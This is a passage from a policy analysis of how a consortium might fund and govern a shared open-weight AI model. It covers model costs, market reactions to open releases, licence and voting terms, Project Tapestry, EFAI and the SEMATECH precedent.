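The price advantage at the top is also smaller. Kimi K3's list price is $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, against $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Mozilla describes this as coming within two points of Fable 5 at 30% of the price. But K3 uses many more tokens to reach an answer. Taboga reports what it cost to run the whole Artificial Analysis index with each model:

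| Model | Weights | Cost of running the index | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Closed | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $640 | 52 |

K3 cost 43% as much as Fable 5 for the same work and was less than half as fast. The cheapest model in the comparison was closed. Open models can also become more expensive. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

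Universities can benefit from existing open models without waiting for a joint one. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a project in which AI writes mathematical proofs about software and a program called Lean checks them. One 13-hour run on a closed model cost about $1,300, and a month at that rate would cost about $70,000. The team instead tried the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which produced substantial proofs that Lean accepted but took 3 hours 50 minutes of active time, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

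### How financial markets react to open releases

Investors' reactions are another kind of evidence, because they reveal who the market expects to gain. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy writing in a personal capacity, compared share prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5% both times, but different companies lost most:

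| Company | Around DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Around Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |

NVIDIA's fall fits the fear that R1 would reduce demand for chips. K3 was large and fairly expensive to use, and the heaviest losses fell on other Chinese developers with similar models. Alibaba and Tencent also publish open models, but they can rely on cloud services and other businesses. Taboga concludes that open models move profits between parts of the industry without eliminating them. He does not claim that the releases caused all of these falls, because both periods coincided with company earnings reports, and fighting between the United States and Iran resumed in July 2026.

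*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) measures how government bond yields, the annual return investors get on a bond, moved around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025. Of these releases, 23 were open and 24 were closed. The measurement for each release runs from 15 trading days before it to 15 days after.

Yields on 30-year US Treasury bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around releases of closed models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. A difference this large, 27 to 30 basis points, would be unlikely to arise by chance. The rise around open releases is less certain on its own, and in some checks Björkegren could not distinguish it from the normal trend.

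The movements did not depend on how good the model was, how far it trailed the frontier or whether an open model came from China. One possible explanation is that investors expect more companies to borrow and invest when a model is free to adapt, which would push yields up. Alternatively, they may expect faster growth or greater danger, or the release dates may have coincided with other news. The study suggests that investors see open and closed releases differently, but it cannot show that open releases make anyone better off.

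### Whether this evidence applies to a consortium's model

A joint model would probably be cheap to use too, provided that enough customers wanted it for several hosts to compete.

The evidence on use is less encouraging. Every heavily used model in Nagle and Yue's data came from a company rather than a university, non-profit or individual. Björkegren's sample also includes only company releases. Neither study can show whether customers would choose a consortium's model or investors would react to one.

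The $24.8 billion does not measure what a joint model would save, because customers could have made those savings with models that already existed. Suppose three firms each use a billion tokens a month, and that average prices are the same as in 2025. A joint model then appears at the usual open price:

| Firm | Monthly bill before | Monthly bill after | Saving from the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
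| Already uses a Chinese open model | $230 | $230 | nothing |
| Uses a closed model because changing its software costs too much | $1,860 | $1,860 | nothing |
| Uses a closed model because its clients forbid Chinese ones, and no other open model is good enough | $1,860 | $230 | $1,630 |

Only the third firm gains, so the value of a joint model depends largely on how many customers are like it. Nagle and Yue list worries about foreign models among the possible reasons for low use, along with habit, brand loyalty and the cost of switching, but they could not separate the effects of each. If firms like the third accounted for 10% of the unrealised savings, a trusted joint model could save them about $2.5 billion a year, more than the $2 billion it cost to build in the earlier example. If they accounted for 1%, it could save them about $250 million a year.

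Mozilla's developer survey suggests that poor model quality is a minor obstacle to using open models. Only 17% of developers named poor performance as a challenge, while 23% named difficult deployment and even more named infrastructure costs. A consortium that wanted to increase use could therefore spend part of its budget on making existing models easier to run.

A joint model could also reduce what companies supply. Taboga's figures suggest that a new open model hurts other open developers most, especially those that depend on selling access to their models. A free, publicly funded model might drive some of them out of the market, leaving users with no more suppliers than before.

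### What a joint model could add

A consortium could still offer five things that users cannot always get from today's free models. Most of them also have a cheaper source:

| Addition | Who gains most | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|
| Supply that outlives one firm's change of strategy | Companies that build products on open models | Use models from several developers and keep copies |
| Known training data | Governments, regulated firms and researchers | Use the smaller fully open models that already exist |
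| Better support for neglected languages | Speakers of those languages and their public services | Adapt an existing open model |
| Independence from Chinese or American law | Governments and firms that cannot use foreign models | Run a foreign model on local machines, or use a model from a trusted country |
| A say in the design | Paying members | Post-train an existing model or commission one |

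A joint model can provide a more lasting supply of open models, because single companies change their minds. Meta had hinted at closing its future models, then published Muse Glimmer in August and promised more. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Companies that publish open models are therefore counting on later returns, and they may stop if those look less likely.

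Having several developers protects users against this. Suppose there are five, each with a 30% chance of stopping within three years. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2%

The danger is a decision that affects many of them together. Suppose four of the five are Chinese, and there is a 20% chance that Beijing forbids them all to publish. The chance of losing every supplier becomes

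(0.2 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.3⁵) ≈ 6.2%

A joint model from outside China, with its own 30% chance of ending, would reduce this to about 1.9%. Its value as insurance comes almost entirely from the risk that one government stops several developers at once. Another independent American or European company would provide the same protection, so governments could instead pay an existing developer to keep publishing.

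**Known training data.** If a developer doesn't disclose what it trained a model on, an organisation that adapts the model cannot find out afterwards. Buyers who must account for a model's training data can already choose Apertus or one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. A joint model would add something new if it came with full information about its training data and was nearly as capable as Kimi K3. Strict data rules may keep it from reaching that level, as they may have done with Apertus.

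**Neglected languages.** The European Commission's adaptation of Mixtral suggests that better support for neglected languages is the easiest benefit to obtain without a frontier model. According to the European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape*, small firms can also get free time on EU supercomputers, and the Latvian company Tilde launched an open model with 30 billion parameters in September 2025. A shared base model would help most with languages that existing models barely know, because further training of those models has little to build on.

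Some communities may not want to contribute to an open model. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the people who provided them. A consortium that publishes everything would have to make exceptions for the community's data to offer those terms.

**Independence from Chinese or American law.** Mozilla reports that Washington decided against a ban on open models. A company that relies on Chinese models could still face a ban later, and the Fable 5 order is a concern for European companies that rely on American models. A joint model protects only against governments that do not control its developer. A joint model led by NVIDIA gives a German hospital a second supplier but leaves it exposed to American law.

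Some of the worry about Chinese models is mistaken. Nagle and Yue have met organisations that believe foreign spies could intercept their requests to a Chinese model even if they run it on their own machines. The requests stay on those machines, and explaining this costs far less than building a new model. Customers who object to the political choices trained into Chinese models can already use American or European open models, so a joint model helps them only if it is better than those. It may well be better, since most of the strongest open models are Chinese.

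**Members would have a say in the design** and could ask for models that companies have less reason to build. Kimi K3 is too large for most organisations to run, and in Mozilla's comparison the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. A group of hospitals or banks might gain more from a better one-server model than from another with trillions of parameters. It would also cost less to train, so fewer members could fund it. But Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. Members that can wait that long may get a model of the quality they want from someone else, though probably not one trained for their own work.

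## How funding, control and licence terms decide who gains

A hospital that joins a consortium to get a model suited to its own work will be disappointed if the members' agreement lets someone else choose the design. Most of the gains from a joint model depend on agreements like this. Eight terms matter most, and members can settle each of them in at least two ways:

| Term | One choice, and who gains | The opposite choice, and who gains |
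|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Cash: the laboratory, which can buy whatever it lacks | In kind: donors with spare machines or staff |
| Votes | One each: small members | In proportion to contributions: the largest funders |
| Size and languages | A very large model in widely spoken languages: hosts, chip makers and big companies | Smaller models in many languages: universities, public services and speakers of neglected languages |
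| Early access | For members: companies that paid | For nobody: outside companies and their customers |
| Licence | Free for any use: hosts and downstream developers | Fees for some uses: the members, who recover part of the cost |
| Adapted versions | The adapter owns them: companies and countries with valuable data | The adapter must publish them: everyone who uses the shared model |
| Delaying the release | Any member can: people exposed to misuse, but also members with rival products | Only a majority can: users waiting for the model |
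| Leaving | At any time: the funder that leaves | Only after long notice: the other members and anyone building on the model |

### Cash, machines and votes

In-kind contributions can be worth much more to the consortium than they cost the donor. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank contributes €100 million in cash and a chip maker contributes computing time that it would normally sell for €100 million. If the chip maker's gross margin is 70% and it had no other buyer for the time, it gives up at most €30 million. It has then borne

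30 ÷ (100 + 30) ≈ 23%

of the combined cost. If votes follow the stated value of contributions, it still has as many as the bank. Members could avoid this by valuing computing time at the lowest price for which they could buy it elsewhere. If the chip maker could have sold the time, its contribution really did cost €100 million.

In October 2026 the European Commission launched RAISE, a programme that gives scientists better access to AI. Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and four other organisations made the first pledges, which can include computing capacity, software licences and access to models. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), donors must show sustained support that goes beyond their direct commercial interests. That requirement is hard to enforce, because researchers who get a company's tools for free also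 come to depend on them.

Voting rules matter most when contributions are unequal. Suppose three members pay 50%, 30% and 20% of the budget, and a decision needs more than half the votes. With one vote each, the two smaller members can spend the largest member's money against its wishes. With votes in proportion to contributions, the smaller two have only 50% between them, so the largest member can veto any decision about the data, the design or the licence. Small countries do better with equal votes, but only if the large funders still join. One compromise is equal votes on rules that affect everyone, such as the licence, and weighted votes on the budget.

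### What to build, and who may use it first

Another small model costs members little, but giving one language more of the training text leaves less for the others, so a consortium could guarantee each language a minimum share. Guaranteeing each of the 24 official languages of the European Union 1% of a training set of 15 trillion tokens would give each at least 150 billion tokens and use 24% of the text. The members would still have to negotiate how to divide the other 76%. Some of the smaller languages may not have that much good text, so someone would also have to pay to collect or translate more.

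Early access can favour some members over others. Hosts need time to prepare their software before they can offer a new model reliably. If all of them get the weights a few weeks early, customers can choose between several hosts on release day. If only one host is a member, it may be the only one offering the model at first and can charge more.

The licence decides whether members can recover any money from those who did not pay. In the earlier example, a host spent $1 to process a million tokens, and customers bought a billion such batches over the model's life. If the licence required large hosts to pay the consortium 20 cents a batch, the consortium would collect

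$0.20 × 1 billion = $200 million

That is a tenth of the $2 billion it spent on the model. Customers would pay about 20% more unless they ran the model themselves. With the fee, the model would also no longer meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

A licence can instead require anyone who distributes an adapted version to publish it on the same terms, which software developers call "copyleft". This would make improvements available to the public, including those made by companies that never joined the project. However, a hospital group might refuse to adapt the model if it had to publish the result, because weights trained on patient records can reveal some of their contents. Letting each organisation keep its own version private makes such users more willing to adapt the model, but the shared model then improves more slowly.

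### Delaying a release, and leaving

A staged release protects outsiders only if someone has the power to stop it. The members could give each member that power, but some may want a delay for reasons other than safety. A member that sells a closed model and expects to lose €10 million a month to the joint one would avoid losing €60 million through a six-month delay, whether or not the danger it cited was real. The members could instead let any member pause the release for a fixed period, say 30 days, and let only independent testers extend it.

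A funder's departure can do more damage than its share of the budget suggests. Suppose a consortium plans to spend €200 million a year for five years, and one government pays 40% of it. If the government leaves after two years, the consortium loses

3 years × €80 million = €240 million

or almost a quarter of the planned €1 billion. If it has spent the first two years on experiments and planned the main training run for the fourth, it may no longer be able to afford the run, and much of the earlier spending will have been wasted.

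Losing a funder is worse when it contributes machines rather than cash, because the consortium keeps any cash it has already received, but a departing company can withdraw its computing time immediately. If the training software was written for that company's chips, the remaining members have to adapt it before they can continue. A consortium can protect itself by collecting money in advance, requiring a year's notice of withdrawal, and keeping copies of the code, data and unfinished weights on machines that no single member owns.

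### How Project Tapestry shares a model

Project Tapestry is an attempt to make members less vulnerable to one another through its technical design. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026, and about 30 researchers and institutional partners met in Paris in May to plan it. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes a repeating cycle:

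1. Every participant receives a copy of a shared base model.
2. Each one trains its copy further on its own data and under its own control.
3. It sends back a weight update, which records how much its training changed each weight. The data stay where they are.
4. Reviewers check the updates, and the project combines the accepted ones into a new version of the base model.
5. The participants receive the new version and start again.

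Each update has a certain influence on the shared model. For any one weight,

new value = old value + (a₁ × change 1) + (a₂ × change 2) + …

where a₁ and a₂ are the influence given to each participant. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50. Training in India raises it by 0.06, and training in Australia raises it by 0.02. With equal influence, the new value is

0.50 + (0.5 × 0.06) + (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.54

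Participants can also adapt the base model for their own use and keep the result. They can publish some of their data, let the consortium train on some without redistributing it, and keep some on their own machines, returning only weight updates. They can use the most sensitive data only in their own versions of the model, which the consortium never sees.

According to the AI Alliance, contributors get access to improved base models, the right to build and own their versions, a record of what they contributed and a say in governance. These benefits are worth most to organisations with data that nobody else has. A country with little data and few machines could download an openly released base model without joining, though it would have no say in governance.

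The project doesn't yet have a base model of its own. Its AI Alliance technical website describes a plan to start from an existing open-weight model and switch to one owned by the consortium once there is enough computing power and data. Until then, participants also depend on the original developer's licence.

### Whether the architecture can prevent capture

At the Paris workshop, Christopher Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, described its aim as "anti-capture". "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you" because someone has changed their business model or strategy, he said. He wants the architecture to prevent this, so that participants don't have to rely only on promises.

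If the project's leaders later close the shared model or favour one member, the other participants lose future updates but keep their own data, copies of the base model and adapted versions. They are therefore better protected than customers of a closed model, though anyone who downloads an open-weight model has a similar advantage.

The harder problem is who controls the next version. Participants train separately, but the project combines their updates centrally, so whoever accepts the updates and decides how much each one counts determines what the shared model learns. Dean Wampler of IBM, who co-leads work on the architecture, proposed handling updates much as open-source software projects handle code changes. Maintainers would have the right to review changes, and the project would keep a history of every contribution so that it could undo a single update.

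If reviewers find a fault in the Indian update straight away, they can subtract its 0.03 and return the weight to 0.51. But if they find the fault three cycles later, every participant has since trained on a model that included the update. Their own updates reflect it, so subtracting 0.03 no longer removes all of its effects. The only sure remedy is to go back to the version before the fault and repeat three cycles of training.

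Privacy measures can also make review harder. Weight updates sometimes reveal information about the data behind them, so the project is considering secure aggregation, a method that lets the centre see only the total of the updates. Reviewers would then be unable to tell which participant sent a harmful update. The project will have to decide, probably separately for each kind of data, whether privacy or inspection matters more.

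Wampler accepted that technical safeguards are not enough and that the project's operating rules must also prevent capture. Those rules matter because a few organisations have prominent roles. The AI Alliance's chairman, Anthony Annunziata, is also an IBM director, and Nguyễn runs Aitomatic, which takes part in the training. This isn't evidence that either company controls the project, but participants have good reason to ask who appoints the maintainers and who can remove them.

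### What Tapestry's first milestone demonstrated

In June 2026 the AI Alliance announced that BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian AI initiative, would help lead the work on distributed training. The joint project completed its first milestone on 1 September, with BharatGen and Monash University in Australia taking part. It trained and tuned shared models at four sites in India, Australia and the United States. The sites exchanged only weights, and each site's training data stayed in place.

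The AI Alliance reports three findings about the training:

- **How often the sites combined their work mattered a great deal.** With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse.
- **Unequal machines limited what the sites learned from each other.** The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one. It finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner.
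- **Training survived interruptions.** When one site dropped out, the others continued from the latest update they had.

The first two findings show how hard it will be to enlarge the project. Frequent merges work better, but each one sends a full set of weight changes over slow connections between countries. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take up 2 terabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, one site would need

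16 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes, to send an uncompressed update. That is manageable once a day but not once a minute. Compression would shorten it considerably.

Unequal hardware also affects who gains. If a site with powerful hardware finishes before its partners have much to share, it learns little from them, though they may learn a lot from it. The shared model then mostly reflects the data of the best-equipped participants. A consortium could make the faster sites wait, but those sites would be paying for idle chips to help the others.

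A fourth result concerned cultural alignment, one of Tapestry's main selling points. The project trained a model further on text from a particular culture, hoping it would adopt that culture's values. The model then answered surveys about values differently, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. In June the Alliance had reported progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. The September result suggests that countries should test how their versions behave in open-ended use rather than rely on questionnaires.

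The milestone showed that separate institutions can train a model together without sharing data or hardware, but it did not test whether they can build one near the frontier. The project planned to work with more participants between September and November and to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026. It expects to attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it has enough computing power, data and money by then.

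### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) separates public ownership from scientific work. The French presidency's announcement of 2 December, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), confirms that the seven founding countries and the European Commission will combine public computing capacity with private investment. Press reports give more detail on the sums and structure.

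The consortium of states that will own the laboratory is to be a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal body that lets EU member states run joint projects. Libnanews reports that other countries can join the consortium, and that the laboratory, a non-profit European company, will choose projects and divide the computing time among them.

This arrangement gives governments control of the company without involving them in every scientific decision. It also leaves users and private donors without a direct vote unless the statutes give them one. An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's management, its first research themes and the rules for allocating public resources. The committee's members, who include Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck network, are researchers and entrepreneurs serving as individuals, not as representatives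 of their employers.

The private partners' five-year pledge of €800 million averages €160 million a year. The founding partners include AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retailer Schwarz Group. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes the whole pledge to these two companies, while Libnanews reports that the organisers have not said how much each partner will give. Both describe the contributions as a mix of money, computing time and engineering help. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* may therefore mislead readers by calling the total of over €1 billion "initial funding", since not all of it is cash.

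AMD may have a commercial reason to contribute. A free general-purpose model would mostly increase NVIDIA's sales, but AMD would benefit if the laboratory's researchers learned to work on its chips and write software for them. Whether this happens depends on how much of AMD's contribution is computing time and which machines the laboratory uses.

A year has 8,760 hours, so the 100 million GPU hours a year that the seven governments may provide, for five years, would equal

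100 million ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips

running continuously. At the Airbus brief's rate of $1.50 an hour, the time would be worth $150 million a year, or about €130 million. It would be almost three times as many chips as the Swiss team used at its peak to train Apertus, but the laboratory has to divide them among its projects. If it ran twenty projects of equal size, each would have about 570 chips, roughly half as many as OpenEuroLLM used for its 9-billion-parameter model. The governments have not said which machines they would provide or whether the laboratory could use thousands of chips in one place.

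EFAI plans to research models of the physical world, new training methods and scientific simulations. This work would mostly help scientists, robot makers and industrial companies at first. A town council that wants a free assistant in its own language would gain less, at least directly.

The licence terms are still undecided, and the laboratory's founders want the results to serve both open science and new companies. If the laboratory publishes its models for any use, companies in countries that paid nothing can also profit from them. If it reserves the rights for new companies, the founders of those companies and their investors gain more, while universities may have to pay for research that governments helped to fund. The organisers expect to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027, so the founding countries still have time to write the terms into the statutes before they provide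 the computing time.

### Comparing the sources of money

Another kind of funder is Current AI, a non-profit launched at a French AI summit in early 2025. It wants to create a free public alternative to commercial AI, for people such as farmers whose languages today's models handle badly. According to Stanciuc's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (2026), the French government gave it €100 million, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations, DeepMind and Salesforce also contributed. Total commitments exceed $400 million. Chief executive Ayah Bdeir says the contributors are funders, not investors.

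Grants suit an open model because the funders do not expect to recover their money from users. But two of the funders, DeepMind and Salesforce, sell AI and could lose interest if the public alternative began to take their customers. Current AI hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Funders have committed about 16% of that, and the full amount would pay for only one $2 billion training run and a modest staff.

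These projects and the NVIDIA-sponsored Nemotron Coalition answer the main questions differently:

| | Project Tapestry | EFAI | Current AI | Nemotron Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main resources | Participants' data, computing power and staff | Public computing time, private money and contributions in kind | Grants from a government, foundations and companies | NVIDIA's money and computing power |
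| Who decides | The project combines updates centrally; its governance rules are provisional | A laboratory owned by a consortium of states | The non-profit | Mainly NVIDIA |
| What contributors get | Their own adapted versions and a say in governance | Influence for states; private partners' rights undecided | No financial return | A part in shaping the model |
| What outsiders get | An open base model, if the project succeeds | Depends on licences not yet written | Free public tools | Open models that they can adapt |
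| Main risk if a funder leaves | Fewer updates, but participants keep their copies | Loss of computing time or of one country's support | Loss of future grants | The sponsor stops paying for new versions |

Tapestry is the best protected against one participant's departure, but no single party is obliged to pay for a large training run. The Nemotron Coalition has a sponsor with enough money, but its other members are the most dependent on that sponsor's plans. EFAI is in between. Its resources would be more secure if the governments signed five-year commitments of computing time, because a change of government in one country could otherwise reduce them halfway through a project.

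### Testing the projects against rules for shared resources

Elinor Ostrom's criterion that people affected by the rules should help change them is one of eight features she found in communities that had long managed fisheries and other shared resources well. Garrido-Merchán adapts all eight to AI. Published weights cannot run out as fish can, so a consortium doesn't need to limit how many people use them. But computing time, money, and the labour of cleaning data and maintaining the model can run out, so Ostrom's criteria apply more to the group that makes a joint model than to the public that downloads it.

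| Ostrom's principle | Project Tapestry | EFAI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries: who belongs and what they share | Contributors describe their data and its permitted uses; membership is still forming | Seven states, with others free to join |
| What members take matches what they give | The project plans to record contributions | Each state's share of the computing time is undecided |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | Contributors get a say, through rules still in preparation | States own the laboratory; users have no announced vote |
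| Members can monitor one another | Reviewers and a history of updates | Depends on the statutes |
| Penalties grow with the offence | Reviewers can reject or undo an update; no wider scale of penalties yet | Depends on the statutes |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | A working group is preparing the rules | Depends on the statutes |
| Governments accept the group's right to organise | Two non-profit bodies | EU law provides the legal form |
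| Small groups work within larger ones | Local versions built on a shared base | National computing centres, a joint consortium and one laboratory |

It is too early to judge either project, because many of the rules do not exist yet. Tapestry's plans come closer to Ostrom's idea of self-government, because those who contribute data are supposed to help decide how the project uses it. EFAI has firmer legal foundations and larger pledges, but the people affected by its models would influence it only through their governments. The AI Alliance is still completing its legal arrangements. In September 2026 one of its non-profit bodies was waiting for the US tax authorities to recognise it as a charity, according to the AI Alliance website.

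Garrido-Merchán says that a shared resource becomes unstable if members can take without contributing. An open-weight consortium deliberately lets outsiders do this, which creates a free-rider problem for companies. Ostrom's rules do not remove the problem, but they suggest reserving benefits that can run out, such as computing time, staff support and votes, for contributors, while the weights can stay free for everyone.

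Ostrom studied people who depended on a resource for their living and often knew one another. Companies in ten countries have weaker ties and can buy AI elsewhere. Her principles are a useful list of what a consortium has to settle, but they do not predict whether it will succeed.

### What SEMATECH did to members' research spending

In 1987 fourteen competing US semiconductor companies founded SEMATECH, a consortium that shared research costs, to improve how they manufactured chips, because they were losing ground to Japanese rivals. The federal government provided about $100 million a year, and the members together roughly matched it. Members also lent the consortium employees, who later brought back what they had learned.

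Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, but at least $1 million and at most $15 million. These limits favoured the largest companies:

| Annual chip sales | 1% of sales | Actual payment | Payment as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $500 million | $5 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $3 billion | $30 million | $15 million | 0.5% |

A small company therefore paid a share of its sales four times as large as the biggest companies did. Cypress Semiconductor, a smaller company that stayed out, publicly opposed the arrangement. A joint AI model could have the same problem if start-ups and large banks had to pay the same minimum fee.

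In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow examined whether consortium membership changed how much companies spent on research. Membership could have raised spending by committing companies to research they would otherwise have neglected because rivals would benefit too. It could also have lowered spending if members shared results and stopped duplicating each other's work.

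Irwin and Klenow compared members' research spending, relative to their sales, with that of other American chip companies before and after SEMATECH began. They estimated that SEMATECH lowered members' total research spending by about $300 million a year, three times the federal subsidy. They took this as evidence that members were sharing research and avoiding duplication. If so, members gained a lot from SEMATECH and had reason to pay for it themselves, which weakens the case for the subsidy.

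Three companies left SEMATECH in the early 1990s, but the consortium kept operating. In 1994 its board decided to stop seeking federal money after 1996, and SEMATECH continued with its members' funding. It could survive the loss of its largest funder because its members used the results in their own factories and had time to prepare.

The spending figures cannot show how much of the abandoned research was duplication and how much might have led to something new. The members were also mostly large, established companies, whose spending might have slowed anyway. Comparing each company with its own past removes some of this problem, but it does not account for any change that affected the larger companies after 1987.

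The comparison with a joint AI model holds best for companies that already train their own models. If several of them shared base training, they would probably cut their separate budgets. Joshua Tan and Jacob Taylor hope for this, and suggest moving up to 70% of that money to other work. Customers would gain if the companies spent the savings on better products, but could lose if the companies made fewer independent attempts to improve the technology. The companies in Lambert's proposal have little base training to cut, so a consortium would mostly add to their spending.

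SEMATECH also had an easier free-rider problem. Outsiders could not quickly copy its results because running a chip factory takes trained people and expensive equipment, whereas anyone can copy published weights in hours. Its budget of about $200 million a year was also a tenth of the $2 billion in the earlier example.

Even so, SEMATECH's members guarded their best manufacturing methods from one another, and the consortium moved towards helping the suppliers that made equipment for all of them. The members of an AI consortium may be just as unwilling to share their best post-training data, but they might find it easier to cooperate on tools they all need, such as software for cleaning data, tests in neglected languages and programs that run models on different makes of chip.
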